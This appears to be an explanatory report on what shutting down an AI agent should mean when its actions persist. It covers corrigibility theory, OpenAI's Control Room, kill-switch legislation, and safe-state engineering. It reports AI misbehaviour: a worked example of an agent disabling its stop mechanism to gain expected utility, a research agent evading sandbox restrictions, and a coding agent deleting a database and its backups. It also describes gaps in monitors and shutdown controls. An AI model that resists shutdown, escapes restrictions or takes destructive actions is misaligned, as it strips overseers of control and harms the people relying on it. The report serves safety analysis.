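# What shutdown should mean for an agent whose actions persist after it stops

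## What an agent can leave running when it stops

In AI safety, shutdown means stopping an AI system, either permanently or until its operators restart it. It raises the most questions for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce answers. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, the AI company Anthropic (2026) noted that researchers have not agreed on what an agent is. Its working definition was an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software services and sending messages to other agents.

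A single command may be enough to end an agent's computation, but by then its actions have usually reached other machines and people, which do not stop with it. In this report, the stop signal is the instruction to shut down, which can come from a person or an automatic monitor, such as a program that halts the agent when its spending passes a limit. A delegate is a person, program or other AI system carrying out a task the agent handed over. A persistent effect is anything the agent caused that continues, or still binds someone, after its computation ends.

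### A purchasing agent on day 10

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to do its purchasing, and the owner sends the stop signal on day 10. By then the agent has placed a standing order with a supplier for one pallet of goods a day for 30 days, starting on day 1, so ten pallets have arrived and twenty have not. It has scheduled a nightly script that checks the firm's stock and emails suppliers for quotes when anything runs low. It has begun moving the customer database to a new system and has copied 6,000 of the 10,000 records. It has asked another company's AI service to compare freight companies. It has also signed a one-year lease on a small warehouse in the firm's name.

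Agents already run businesses with obligations on this scale. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent comes to $270,000 over the term. Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay, Fortune (2026) reported. If Luna were switched off, Andon Labs would still be responsible for the rent and the wages. Unlike Luna, the purchasing agent in the example signed its lease itself.

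### Five kinds of persistent effect

Persistent effects differ in what keeps them going, and this largely determines who can end them.

Automatic processes are programs, timers and triggers that run without the agent, like the nightly script. Stopping them can be difficult even on a single computer. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three coding agents, with five runs each. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used its own command for stopping a background task, the command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI stopped the right task. Google's Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task.

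Delegated tasks continue after an agent stops because somebody or something else is doing them. The AI service comparing freight companies will finish its comparison even if the purchasing agent no longer exists to read it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) names a version of this risk, in which an operator terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it launched keep running "invisibly and ungoverned". The paper's remedy is to pass the interruption down to the sub-agents.

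Passing on the order to stop may not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent has put a message in a remote worker's queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token (the digital key that proves its permissions) and sees the agent's process exit. But the queue accepted the message before any of this happened, so the worker can still act on it and complete the reservation. Deleting the worker is not a good solution, since it may be doing authorised work for somebody else. In the paper's own tests, which involved no live providers, both runs that relied on cancellation alone let an already scheduled action through.

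Commitments to others, such as the standing order and the lease, persist because someone outside the firm may rely on them. Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, a contract does not lose its validity merely because no person reviewed or intervened in its formation. The commission adopted the text in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024), but a model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. United States federal law already contains a similar rule for "electronic agents", in the text that Justia reproduces, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. So the owner might dispute the agent's authority to rent a warehouse, but could not escape the lease just by pointing out that software signed it.

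Half-finished changes cause trouble just by being left as they are. After the stop, the new customer system lacks four thousand customers, and the old one lacks any corrections staff have made in the new one, so neither is safe to rely on alone. Finishing the move, or never starting it, would have been better than leaving it as it stood on day 10.

The last kind is finished changes that cannot be recalled, such as the emails the script has already sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of 998,481 looked irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as its example. Its own Claude model classified the actions, and the sample covered isolated actions rather than whole tasks. The risk grows over a long job. If every action had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 200 actions would have about an 80% chance of taking at least one irreversible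 action. Real actions are not independent, so the 80% figure is only a rough guide.

Whether a change can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that an AI coding agent deleted a company's entire database, along with its backups, in nine seconds. The company could not reverse the deletion and began rebuilding what it could from payment, calendar and email records. Railway, the hosting firm, later told Live Science that it had restored the data from its own backups.

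Access can also outlast an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists "authority persistence" among six kinds of persistence in AI systems, meaning that credentials or permission to act remain after the original interaction. The strictest setting in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) would remove an agent's access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points as soon as its task is complete, without waiting for a stop signal. Lu adds saved instructions and shared memory, which other programs may pick up after the run has ended. An unused password does nothing, so it is better to treat access as a source of new persistent effects than as a sixth kind in this scheme, though it still has to be checked.

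### Utility functions and the incentive to keep going

Theoretical work on shutdown often describes an agent by its utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent's objective favours. Since an agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest total.

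Suppose the purchasing agent is choosing between two suppliers. One is reliable, and an order from it has a utility of 60. The other is cheaper, so an order from it has a utility of 80 if it arrives, but there is a one-in-five chance that it never does, which has a utility of −10. The cheaper supplier's expected utility is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × (−10) = 62, so the agent orders from it. Doubling all the utilities, or adding 1,000 to each, would not change the choice, because only the comparison matters.

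An agent like this has a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it one. Suppose finishing the whole assignment is worth 100, a stop on day 10 is worth 30, and the agent puts the chance of a stop at 10%. Leaving the stop mechanism alone has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 93. If the agent can disable the mechanism at a loss of 2, it gets 98, so it disables the mechanism. The calculation requires no fear of being switched off or wish to survive, only that a stopped agent gets less purchasing done.

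### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this difficulty into a formal problem. Three of the four researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at Oxford. Corrigibility is their word for an agent's readiness to tolerate or assist people's attempts to correct it, and shutdown is the crudest form of correction. In their model the agent acts once, then observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, then acts once more. The programmers have two utility functions. The task utility function, U_N, expresses what they want from the agent in normal operation, and it may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility function, U_S, is meant to make the agent shut down. The problem is to combine them into one function, U, that meets five desiderata:

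1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause someone else to press it.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Only the fourth of the five applies to anything other than the agent itself, and it covers only agents that the agent created. It does not cover the supplier, the landlord or an AI service that another company was already running.

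The obvious way to combine the functions, using U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed, even though each function works well enough alone. If U_S gives a clean shutdown 30 and continued work is worth 100, the agent will accept some loss to keep the button unpressed. If U_S gives it 150, the agent does better by getting the button pressed, for example by alarming its owner. Setting the value at exactly 100 removes both incentives until the agent negotiates a good discount that raises the value of continued work to 120, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown again.

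Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction that moves with the agent's prospects. For each first action it adds to U_S the amount

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press],

where E stands for expected value. Whichever way the button goes, the agent now expects the same total. The correction cancels out everything in U_S that could have influenced the first action, and the agent behaves until the stop signal as if nobody would ever press the button. It does shut down when someone presses it.

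This approach does not satisfy the fourth desideratum. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. They prove that it would not give up anything, however small, to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command, because f compensates it for any loss under U_S. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent would not spend a minute giving its nightly script an off switch.

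A coin toss shows that the third desideratum also fails. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails nothing, so watching the toss is worth 5. Building a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails is worth 10, because the agent's calculation counts only the cases where the button stays unpressed, and with the arm those are all heads. According to *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal companion to the 2015 paper, results like these follow directly from expected-utility maximisation and don't depend on anything specific to shutdown. Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five desiderata.

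All of this takes U_S as given. In the simplest version of the model, the programmers already have a test that sorts the agent's possible final actions into those that count as shutting down and those that don't. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that programmers could not realistically expect to have U_S ready-made, because specifying a safe shutdown is already a hard problem. It returns to this problem near the end with the example of an agent that has begun constructing a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

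Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, later separated the two difficulties of finding a function that really does mean shutting down and making the agent switch to it without caring whether the switch happens. He says that to shut down, the agent should suspend itself safely to disk "and possibly safely abort plans in progress". The word "possibly" leaves open whether shutdown includes aborting those plans, which is the main question for the purchasing agent.

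### What the owner might mean by "shut down"

The firm's owner could be asking for at least five things on day 10. All of them concern what happens once the stop signal arrives. Whether the agent has an abortable plan, meaning one that can switch at any time to having very little net effect on the world, depends instead on how it has worked up to then.

- Halting in place ends the agent's computation and changes nothing else, so twenty more pallets arrive, the script runs again that night and the customer records stay split between two systems.
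- Reaching a safe state means stopping only when nobody is at undue risk from the stop, which here might require one complete customer database that staff can use.
- Cancelling calls off whatever has not yet happened, including the undelivered pallets, the script's future runs, the research task and, if the landlord agrees, the rest of the lease.
- Undoing restores the firm's affairs to how they stood before day 1, so that the ten delivered pallets go back as well, with compensating actions, such as a payment to the supplier, for whatever nobody can reverse.
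- Winding down brings each persistent effect to an orderly end without necessarily reversing anything, for example by finishing the database move, collecting the research and handing the lease to a member of staff.

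## Stopping the computation and leaving everything else in place

Halting in place, the narrowest of the five meanings, allows the agent no action after the stop signal, not even cleanup.

An agent's computation usually consists of an AI model, which produces text, and an ordinary program that sends the model instructions, carries out the commands in its output and feeds back the results. Operators can stop the model without stopping the program. They can also take away the agent's access and prevent it from starting again, so shutdown has four layers.

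### What each layer stops

The shallowest layer of shutdown is stopping the model's output, which engineers call stopping inference. The purchasing agent then can't decide anything new, so it places no more orders and signs no more leases. But commands the model has already issued may keep running. If the model was directing the copying of each batch of customer records, the copying stops too. If it wrote and started a program to copy them, that program continues past record 6,000 and may reach 10,000 with nobody checking the results.

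Ending the surrounding program should also end the copying, as long as the copying runs inside it and the operator actually ends it. The background task survived Claude Code's own stop command, so it is worth checking. The nightly script will still run, because the computer's scheduler starts it, not the agent's program.

Revoking the agent's credentials, such as its passwords and access tokens, is the only one of these measures that affects the script. The script still starts every night, but if it logs in to the firm's email as the agent, it can't send anything. This works best when the agent has its own login. If the purchasing agent used the owner's login, revoking it would lock her out too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent credentials that expire and an identity separate from the person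 who launched it.

Strictly speaking, revoking credentials goes beyond halting in place, because it breaks the script, which would otherwise have kept working, and staff who rely on its quotes would stop getting them. Operators may still want to revoke the credentials, but they should know that this ends a persistent effect.

Blocking a restart matters because many agents start up when a message arrives or a timer goes off. When the other company's AI service returns its freight comparison, the reply could start a new session of the purchasing agent, which might find the unfinished database move and resume it. Blocking restarts prevents this, and it also leaves the reply unread.

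Stopping the computation doesn't affect the standing order, the lease or the freight research itself, since the supplier, the landlord and the other company don't depend on the agent's computer. The emails already sent remain in the suppliers' inboxes.

### OpenAI's Control Room

Control Room, which OpenAI uses to stop jobs in its own research, shows how a company can stop a model's output without relying on the surrounding program. OpenAI announced it in a blog post on 9 November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds*. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

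1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test of a model. The job's program registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier, which links it to an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do).
2. The program attaches this identifier to every request it sends to an inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. Before fulfilling a request, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to run.
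4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The job's program can keep sending requests, but the engine refuses them, so the model produces no more output for that job.

The job's program may therefore keep running after the stop. According to CIOL, OpenAI accepted this because its teams write many research programs that change often and may contain bugs, so relying on each program to end itself would be unreliable. Those programs reach the models through far fewer routes, and OpenAI put the check there. One stop also covers every model working under the same job identifier.

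A stop can take up to 35 seconds to work. The engines handle too many requests to check with Control Room every time, so they rely partly on a cache of recent answers, and a cached permission can briefly remain in effect after the stop. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The coding agent that deleted a company's database and backups did so in nine seconds, so a 35-second delay can leave time for serious damage.

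If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests that need its permission until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents anybody, including an AI agent, from freeing a job by knocking out the service. However, an outage also halts every affected job at whatever point it has reached, though nobody decided to stop it. That is probably acceptable in research, where the usual harm is lost time. A firm whose purchasing agent stopped during every outage would need to be much more careful about what the agent left half done.

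The public evidence for Control Room comes almost entirely from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has not released independent test results, an independent security assessment or figures on how often it has used the system. OpenAI runs continuous checks for unauthorised inference engines that might bypass Control Room. The system covers only internal research, and OpenAI has separate ways of taking the models behind ChatGPT offline.

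If the purchasing agent ran under a system like this, the stop would prevent new decisions but would not affect the nightly script, unless the script used the model to write its emails under the same job identifier. The stop could not affect a script that used another company's model.

### The September run

A fast shutdown mechanism doesn't help much if nobody is sure whether to use it. In September 2026 an OpenAI research agent got around the internet restrictions in its training environment and reached an outside chatbot. CIOL reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and that a human reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes after that. Staff did not shut down the training run until about two and a half hours after the alert, and they had to do it by hand. "The run did not stop automatically as expected," OpenAI said in a statement quoted by NDTV,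 and this caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it.

Control Room would make the final step faster and more reliable, but it would not settle who should decide to stop a run. The 35 seconds begin only when a stop instruction reaches Control Room. If the same confusion had arisen with the system in place and the monitor had again failed to order a stop, the run could have lasted just as long. OpenAI has since connected its monitors to Control Room so that they can order a stop directly, which may remove that cause of delay. The company has not shown that the system would have prevented the earlier incidents.

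### What lawmakers have meant by "shut down"

US lawmakers have also proposed making companies keep a working off switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The small firm in the example would fall well below these limits, but the company that supplies its model might not.

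The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The bill defines nine terms, but "shut down" is not one of them. Shutting down presumably means more than stopping inference, which is already on the list, but the bill doesn't specify what. It can't mean deleting the model, because a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

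The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes responses ranging from slowing a system down to "a full shutdown", but doesn't define a full shutdown either. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* interprets stopping inference as preventing a model from processing new requests, which is close to what Control Room does.

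The bill addresses some consequences of a stop. In writing its rules, the department would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. After an emergency order, the company would have to tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them. These provisions concern people who lose something when the AI stops working. The bill does not cover effects that continue after the stop, such as a standing order, and does not require the company to notify suppliers or landlords.

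The omission is odd because Lieu's examples of AI that acts include financial transactions and transport systems, where stopping a model's output could leave a trade half settled or a vehicle moving. The EU's AI Act provides for a stop that brings a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. The House bill would give the department 180 days to publish shutdown standards, which could fill this gap, but companies would be free to ignore them.

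The purchasing agent could also keep buying, perhaps less competently, if a shutdown order stopped its model and the supplier switched customers to an earlier version as a backup. That would suit the firm if the fault lay in the newer model rather than in the agent, but the owner might assume that her agent had stopped.

*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill, now H.R. 9917, was still with the House Homeland Security Committee as of 26 November 2026, and that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The article also points out that the bill doesn't match the incident that preceded it, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others. The bill therefore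 largely excludes internal research, the setting for which OpenAI built Control Room.

A Senate proposal has made less progress. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* quotes Kennedy describing a kill switch as "basically an emergency shut-off". Under the bill, the companies themselves would be responsible for using it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions. He was objecting to the breadth of the requirement, but his example also shows why an emergency shut-off needs a fuller definition.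 If the software halted halfway through checking a patient's prescriptions, the doctor might not know which ones it had checked.

### The case for halting in place

There are good reasons to make halting in place the first response to a stop signal, even though it may look like an incomplete shutdown because of everything it leaves running.

Stopping only the computation is simple because whoever does it does not need to know what the agent was doing. Control Room can use the same mechanism for training experiments, tests and data processing because it needs only a job identifier. Cancelling the purchasing agent's commitments would require knowing what they are, the terms of each and which ones the firm still wants.

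Stopping the computation is also comparatively easy to verify. An engineer can test whether the model still responds to requests from a stopped job and whether the agent's program is still running. Under the House bill, companies would have to confirm that they had carried out an emergency order, and officials would then check through audits, operating data or inspections. Such checks are practical when the order is to stop inference. No comparable test shows that an agent has wound down its affairs properly, because people can disagree about what "properly" requires.

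Even a simple stop needs to be tested, because a status message may be wrong. In a question on Microsoft's support site, *unexpected behavior in background responses api*, a user reports cancelling a job within a second of starting it. The service first listed the job as cancelled, but a few minutes later listed it as completed, with the full response available. This is one person's account, but it suggests an easy test, which is to check later whether any output has appeared.

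Speed matters most when the agent is doing harm. If the purchasing agent is placing a bad order every minute, a stop that takes 35 seconds prevents nearly all the orders it would have placed over the next hour. Spending that hour deciding how to reverse the first few orders would allow about 60 more.

Halting in place also does not rely on the agent's judgement, which is valuable when the agent is the reason for the stop. Suppose the owner suspects that the purchasing agent has been favouring one supplier. If she tells it to wind down its own contracts, it keeps its access for longer and chooses which contracts to keep. Halting it in place prevents this and preserves the evidence, since the agent cannot rewrite the order history while tidying up.

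Finally, halting first leaves most other choices open. The owner can still cancel the standing order or finish the database move tomorrow. If the agent had cancelled everything immediately, she might not be able to get the same price or the same warehouse again. But the choices expire. Another pallet arrives each day she takes to decide, and a notice period in the lease might run out before she reads it.

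### Half-finished work

The standing order and the lease are at least intact on day 10. Someone can read the terms and decide what to do, and the cost of a delay is roughly predictable. The database move is a harder case for halting in place, because the harm depends on when the agent stops. Stopping before the first record moved or after the last would have done little harm.

Some interruptions are worse. Suppose the agent is replacing the firm's only packaging supplier, and the stop arrives when the agent has cancelled the old contract but not yet signed the new one. The model's next output would have placed the replacement order, but the stop prevents it. Either contract would have been acceptable, but halting between them leaves the firm with no packaging.

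How often this happens depends on how the agent works and on what triggers the stop. Suppose a database move takes six hours and the stop signal arrives at a random time in a ten-day period. The chance of interrupting the move is 6 in 240, or 2.5%. If the agent did one such job every day, the chance would be 25%. Real stop signals are unlikely to be random, because monitors react to what agents do, so stops will tend to arrive during work that is risky to interrupt. A spending limit takes effect while the agent is buying things, and a monitor looking for suspicious changes to data is most likely to stop an agent while it is changing data.

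Finishing is still not always the better option. If the owner stopped the agent because it was corrupting customer records as it copied them, stopping at 6,000 protects the other 4,000. Whether the incomplete move is better than a finished one depends on whether the agent was working properly, and this may be unclear when a monitor sends the stop signal. A rule that always lets the agent finish would protect the firm from interruptions but would let a faulty or dishonest agent continue. Always halting in place would stop such an agent but would also interrupt one that was working properly.

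Halting in place is therefore easiest to defend when a capable person can take over soon and can see what the agent was doing. The second condition can fail without anyone noticing. A model's working memory may hold the only explanation of why it copied the records in a certain order, or the only note that a contract needs a signature by Friday. If ending the program deletes that memory, the person taking over loses information they need. Operators can avoid this by saving the agent's logs and working memory before they end its program, or by having the agent keep a list of its commitments somewhere else as it works. Otherwise, the owner may not learn about a commitment such as the warehouse lease until the rent is due.

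## Coming to a halt in a safe state

A system is in a safe state when stopping the agent puts nobody at undue risk. For the purchasing agent, the system includes the firm's staff, customers and suppliers, and the computers they use. Turning the agent off can leave the system unsafe, as it would if a stop on day 10 left the customer records split between two databases. The system can also be safe while the agent is still on, for example if the agent can no longer buy anything but can still tell staff what it has ordered.

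Reaching a safe state may take some work after the stop signal, which halting in place doesn't allow. It usually takes less work than cancelling everything, because a standing order or a lease can stay in force without endangering anyone. Stopping almost any useful system causes some trouble, so somebody has to judge how much is "undue".

### How engineers stop machines

Makers of industrial machinery have long treated stopping a machine and cutting its power as separate matters. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

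- A Category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts at once, and they come to rest however they can.
- A Category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine brings its parts to rest under control, and then cuts it.
- A Category 2 stop brings the parts to rest under control and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power immediately isn't always the safest choice. A heavy saw blade can spin for a long time after its motor loses power, whereas a powered motor can brake it. But a machine left with its power on could start moving again, and the standard accepts only Category 0 and Category 1 for emergency stops.

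A Category 0 stop would halt the purchasing agent in place. A Category 1 stop would let it finish the database move and then remove its access. A Category 2 stop would end its buying but leave its access in place, so that it could resume. The comparison is limited because most of a machine's danger comes from its own motion, which ends when the machine stops, whereas the supplier's lorries would still deliver the pallets however the agent was stopped.

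A nuclear reactor is closer to the agent in this respect. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material it has produced keeps decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6 or 7% of what the reactor made at full power, and after a day it is still around half a percent. In a large reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, the initial decay heat is around 200 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if nothing carries it away. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling and three cores melted.

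A reactor that has stopped is therefore safe only for as long as its cooling works. An AI agent's safe state can have the same weakness. If the purchasing agent stops between packaging contracts and the firm has three weeks of packaging in stock, the firm is safe for three weeks, and after that only if somebody has found another supplier. So a description of a safe state ought to include how long it will last and who has to do what to maintain it.

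### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and for running critical infrastructure. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

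Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. The wording literally requires only the AI system to be in one, but the more convincing reading is that the halt must also be safe for the people and systems it affects, because the article's stated purpose for human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A program that closes without crashing or losing data doesn't serve that purpose if it leaves an electricity network without a controller. The article lists the power to reverse a system's output separately, which suggests that a safe halt doesn't require undoing what the system has done.

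The small firm's purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, the developer could build the stop into the product or specify measures for the firm to put in place. The law therefore largely leaves the first decision about what is safe to the developer.

### Cruise: moving to a safer place

Two robotaxi incidents show how hard it is to choose a safe state in advance. Nobody sent the cars a stop signal in either case, but they followed fallback behaviour that their makers had designed to be safe.

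On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

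Cruise had programmed its cars to respond to a collision either by pulling over out of traffic or by staying where they were. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. The car's map also had an error, as Cruise later acknowledged, so the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane.

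The software never recognised that there was a person under the car. It stopped the manoeuvre early because a wheel was slipping against her legs, and it treated the slipping as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the standard defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the one with the least risk. He argues that a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff would have been justified. Cruise's remote staff had video and sound from the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

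California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the day after the crash. Cruise paused its driverless fleet two days later and then recalled the software in 950 cars. The company said the car would have stayed still with the updated software. Cruise had gone out of business by the time NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation, according to the agency's *ODI Resume* (2025).

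Cruise spent about three weeks searching driving records and running simulations, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company could test a fallback for a long time without finding a fault that rare.

### Waymo: staying put

Waymo's cars did the opposite during a power cut on 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car that is unsure may ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that these requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm. The remote workers took longer than usual to answer, and some cars stayed stopped at intersections.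 Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, a category the commission uses for cars that need outside help to proceed. Waymo cautioned that not all of these stops happened at dark traffic lights and that ordinary congestion may have caused some. In more than 96% of the stops, the car continued by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. SFCTA, the county's transport planning authority, reported at least 63 retrievals. It also reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars.

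Most of the fleet's decisions that day were good. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The harm came from a small number of stops in bad places, described in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked fire crews on their way to two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut. A public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

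Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 pm and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The agency said it could not easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Its count of 42 reported incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, probably reflects both.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark intersections with fewer requests for help. It has also set up an alert for sudden rises in those requests.

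### Why neither rule is safe everywhere

Judging by the Cruise crash alone, a car should stay still when in doubt, but judging by the power cut alone, it should get out of the way. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have shifted toward getting out of the way before its crash, after heavy criticism of robotaxis that had stopped and blocked traffic.

The more useful difference between the two cases is what waiting could achieve. If Cruise's car had waited a few more seconds, remote staff could have seen and heard that a person was under it, and the car would have blocked a lane in the meantime. Waymo's cars did wait for a human, but the power cut left hundreds of them needing help at the same time, when there was only enough human attention for a few.

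Stopping in a lane may also be tolerable for one car but dangerous when several do it together. One San Francisco resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos had crowded the intersection outside his apartment. Similarly, if an AI company stopped thousands of purchasing agents at once, the firms using them could all call the same few suppliers to ask what was still on order. Testing the stop on one agent would not reveal this problem.

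### Carey and Everitt's conditions

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines harmless shutdown mathematically. Its model has an AI system, a human who may ask it to shut down, and the human's utility, U. Zero is the neutral level of utility, so an outcome below zero leaves the human worse off than is acceptable. H = 0 means that the human asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system has shut down, along with any subagents. π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions.

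The first condition is obedience:

P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The condition requires that the agent and its subagents shut down with certainty if someone makes the request. The "do" means that the request arrives regardless of the circumstances, so the condition also covers situations in which the human would never have asked. Because S includes subagents, an agent cannot satisfy the condition by stopping itself and leaving copies running. The model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown because an agent that earlier created subagents it cannot control may decide to obey and still fail to shut them down.

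The condition closest to a safe state is caution:

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Here U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if the system shut down, whether or not it really does. An agent is cautious if shutting it down would, on average, leave the human no worse off than the neutral level. Carey and Everitt added this condition to prevent an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. If the purchasing agent kept the only list of the firm's supplier accounts, the owner might sensibly decide never to stop it, so even an obedient agent would keep running. Caution rules this out because stopping the agent would leave the firm in trouble.

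Their third condition, vigilance, requires the human to ask for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping the agent has a higher expected utility than letting it continue. The agent must make sure she is vigilant, so it can't hide problems from her.

Carey and Everitt prove that if an agent meets all three conditions, the human's expected utility is at least zero. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. When she doesn't ask, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and the caution condition guarantees that always stopping has an expected utility of at least zero.

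The guarantee is limited because caution is based on average utility, so an agent can count as cautious even if stopping it at certain moments would be very harmful. For the purchasing agent, suppose as before that a stop at a random time has a 2.5% chance of interrupting the six-hour database move. If a stop during the move has a utility of −200 for the owner and a stop at any other time has a utility of 10, the average is 0.975 × 10 + 0.025 × (−200) = 4.75. The agent counts as cautious although an interrupted move would be a disaster. Carey and Everitt suggest that a long task can be treated as a separate shutdown problem at each step. If caution were required at every step, the agent would have to plan the move so that a stop in any hour was acceptable.

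U is also the utility of one human, so a customer, a landlord or a pedestrian counts only as far as that human cares about them. A safe state is a stricter standard because it covers anyone the stop might put at risk.

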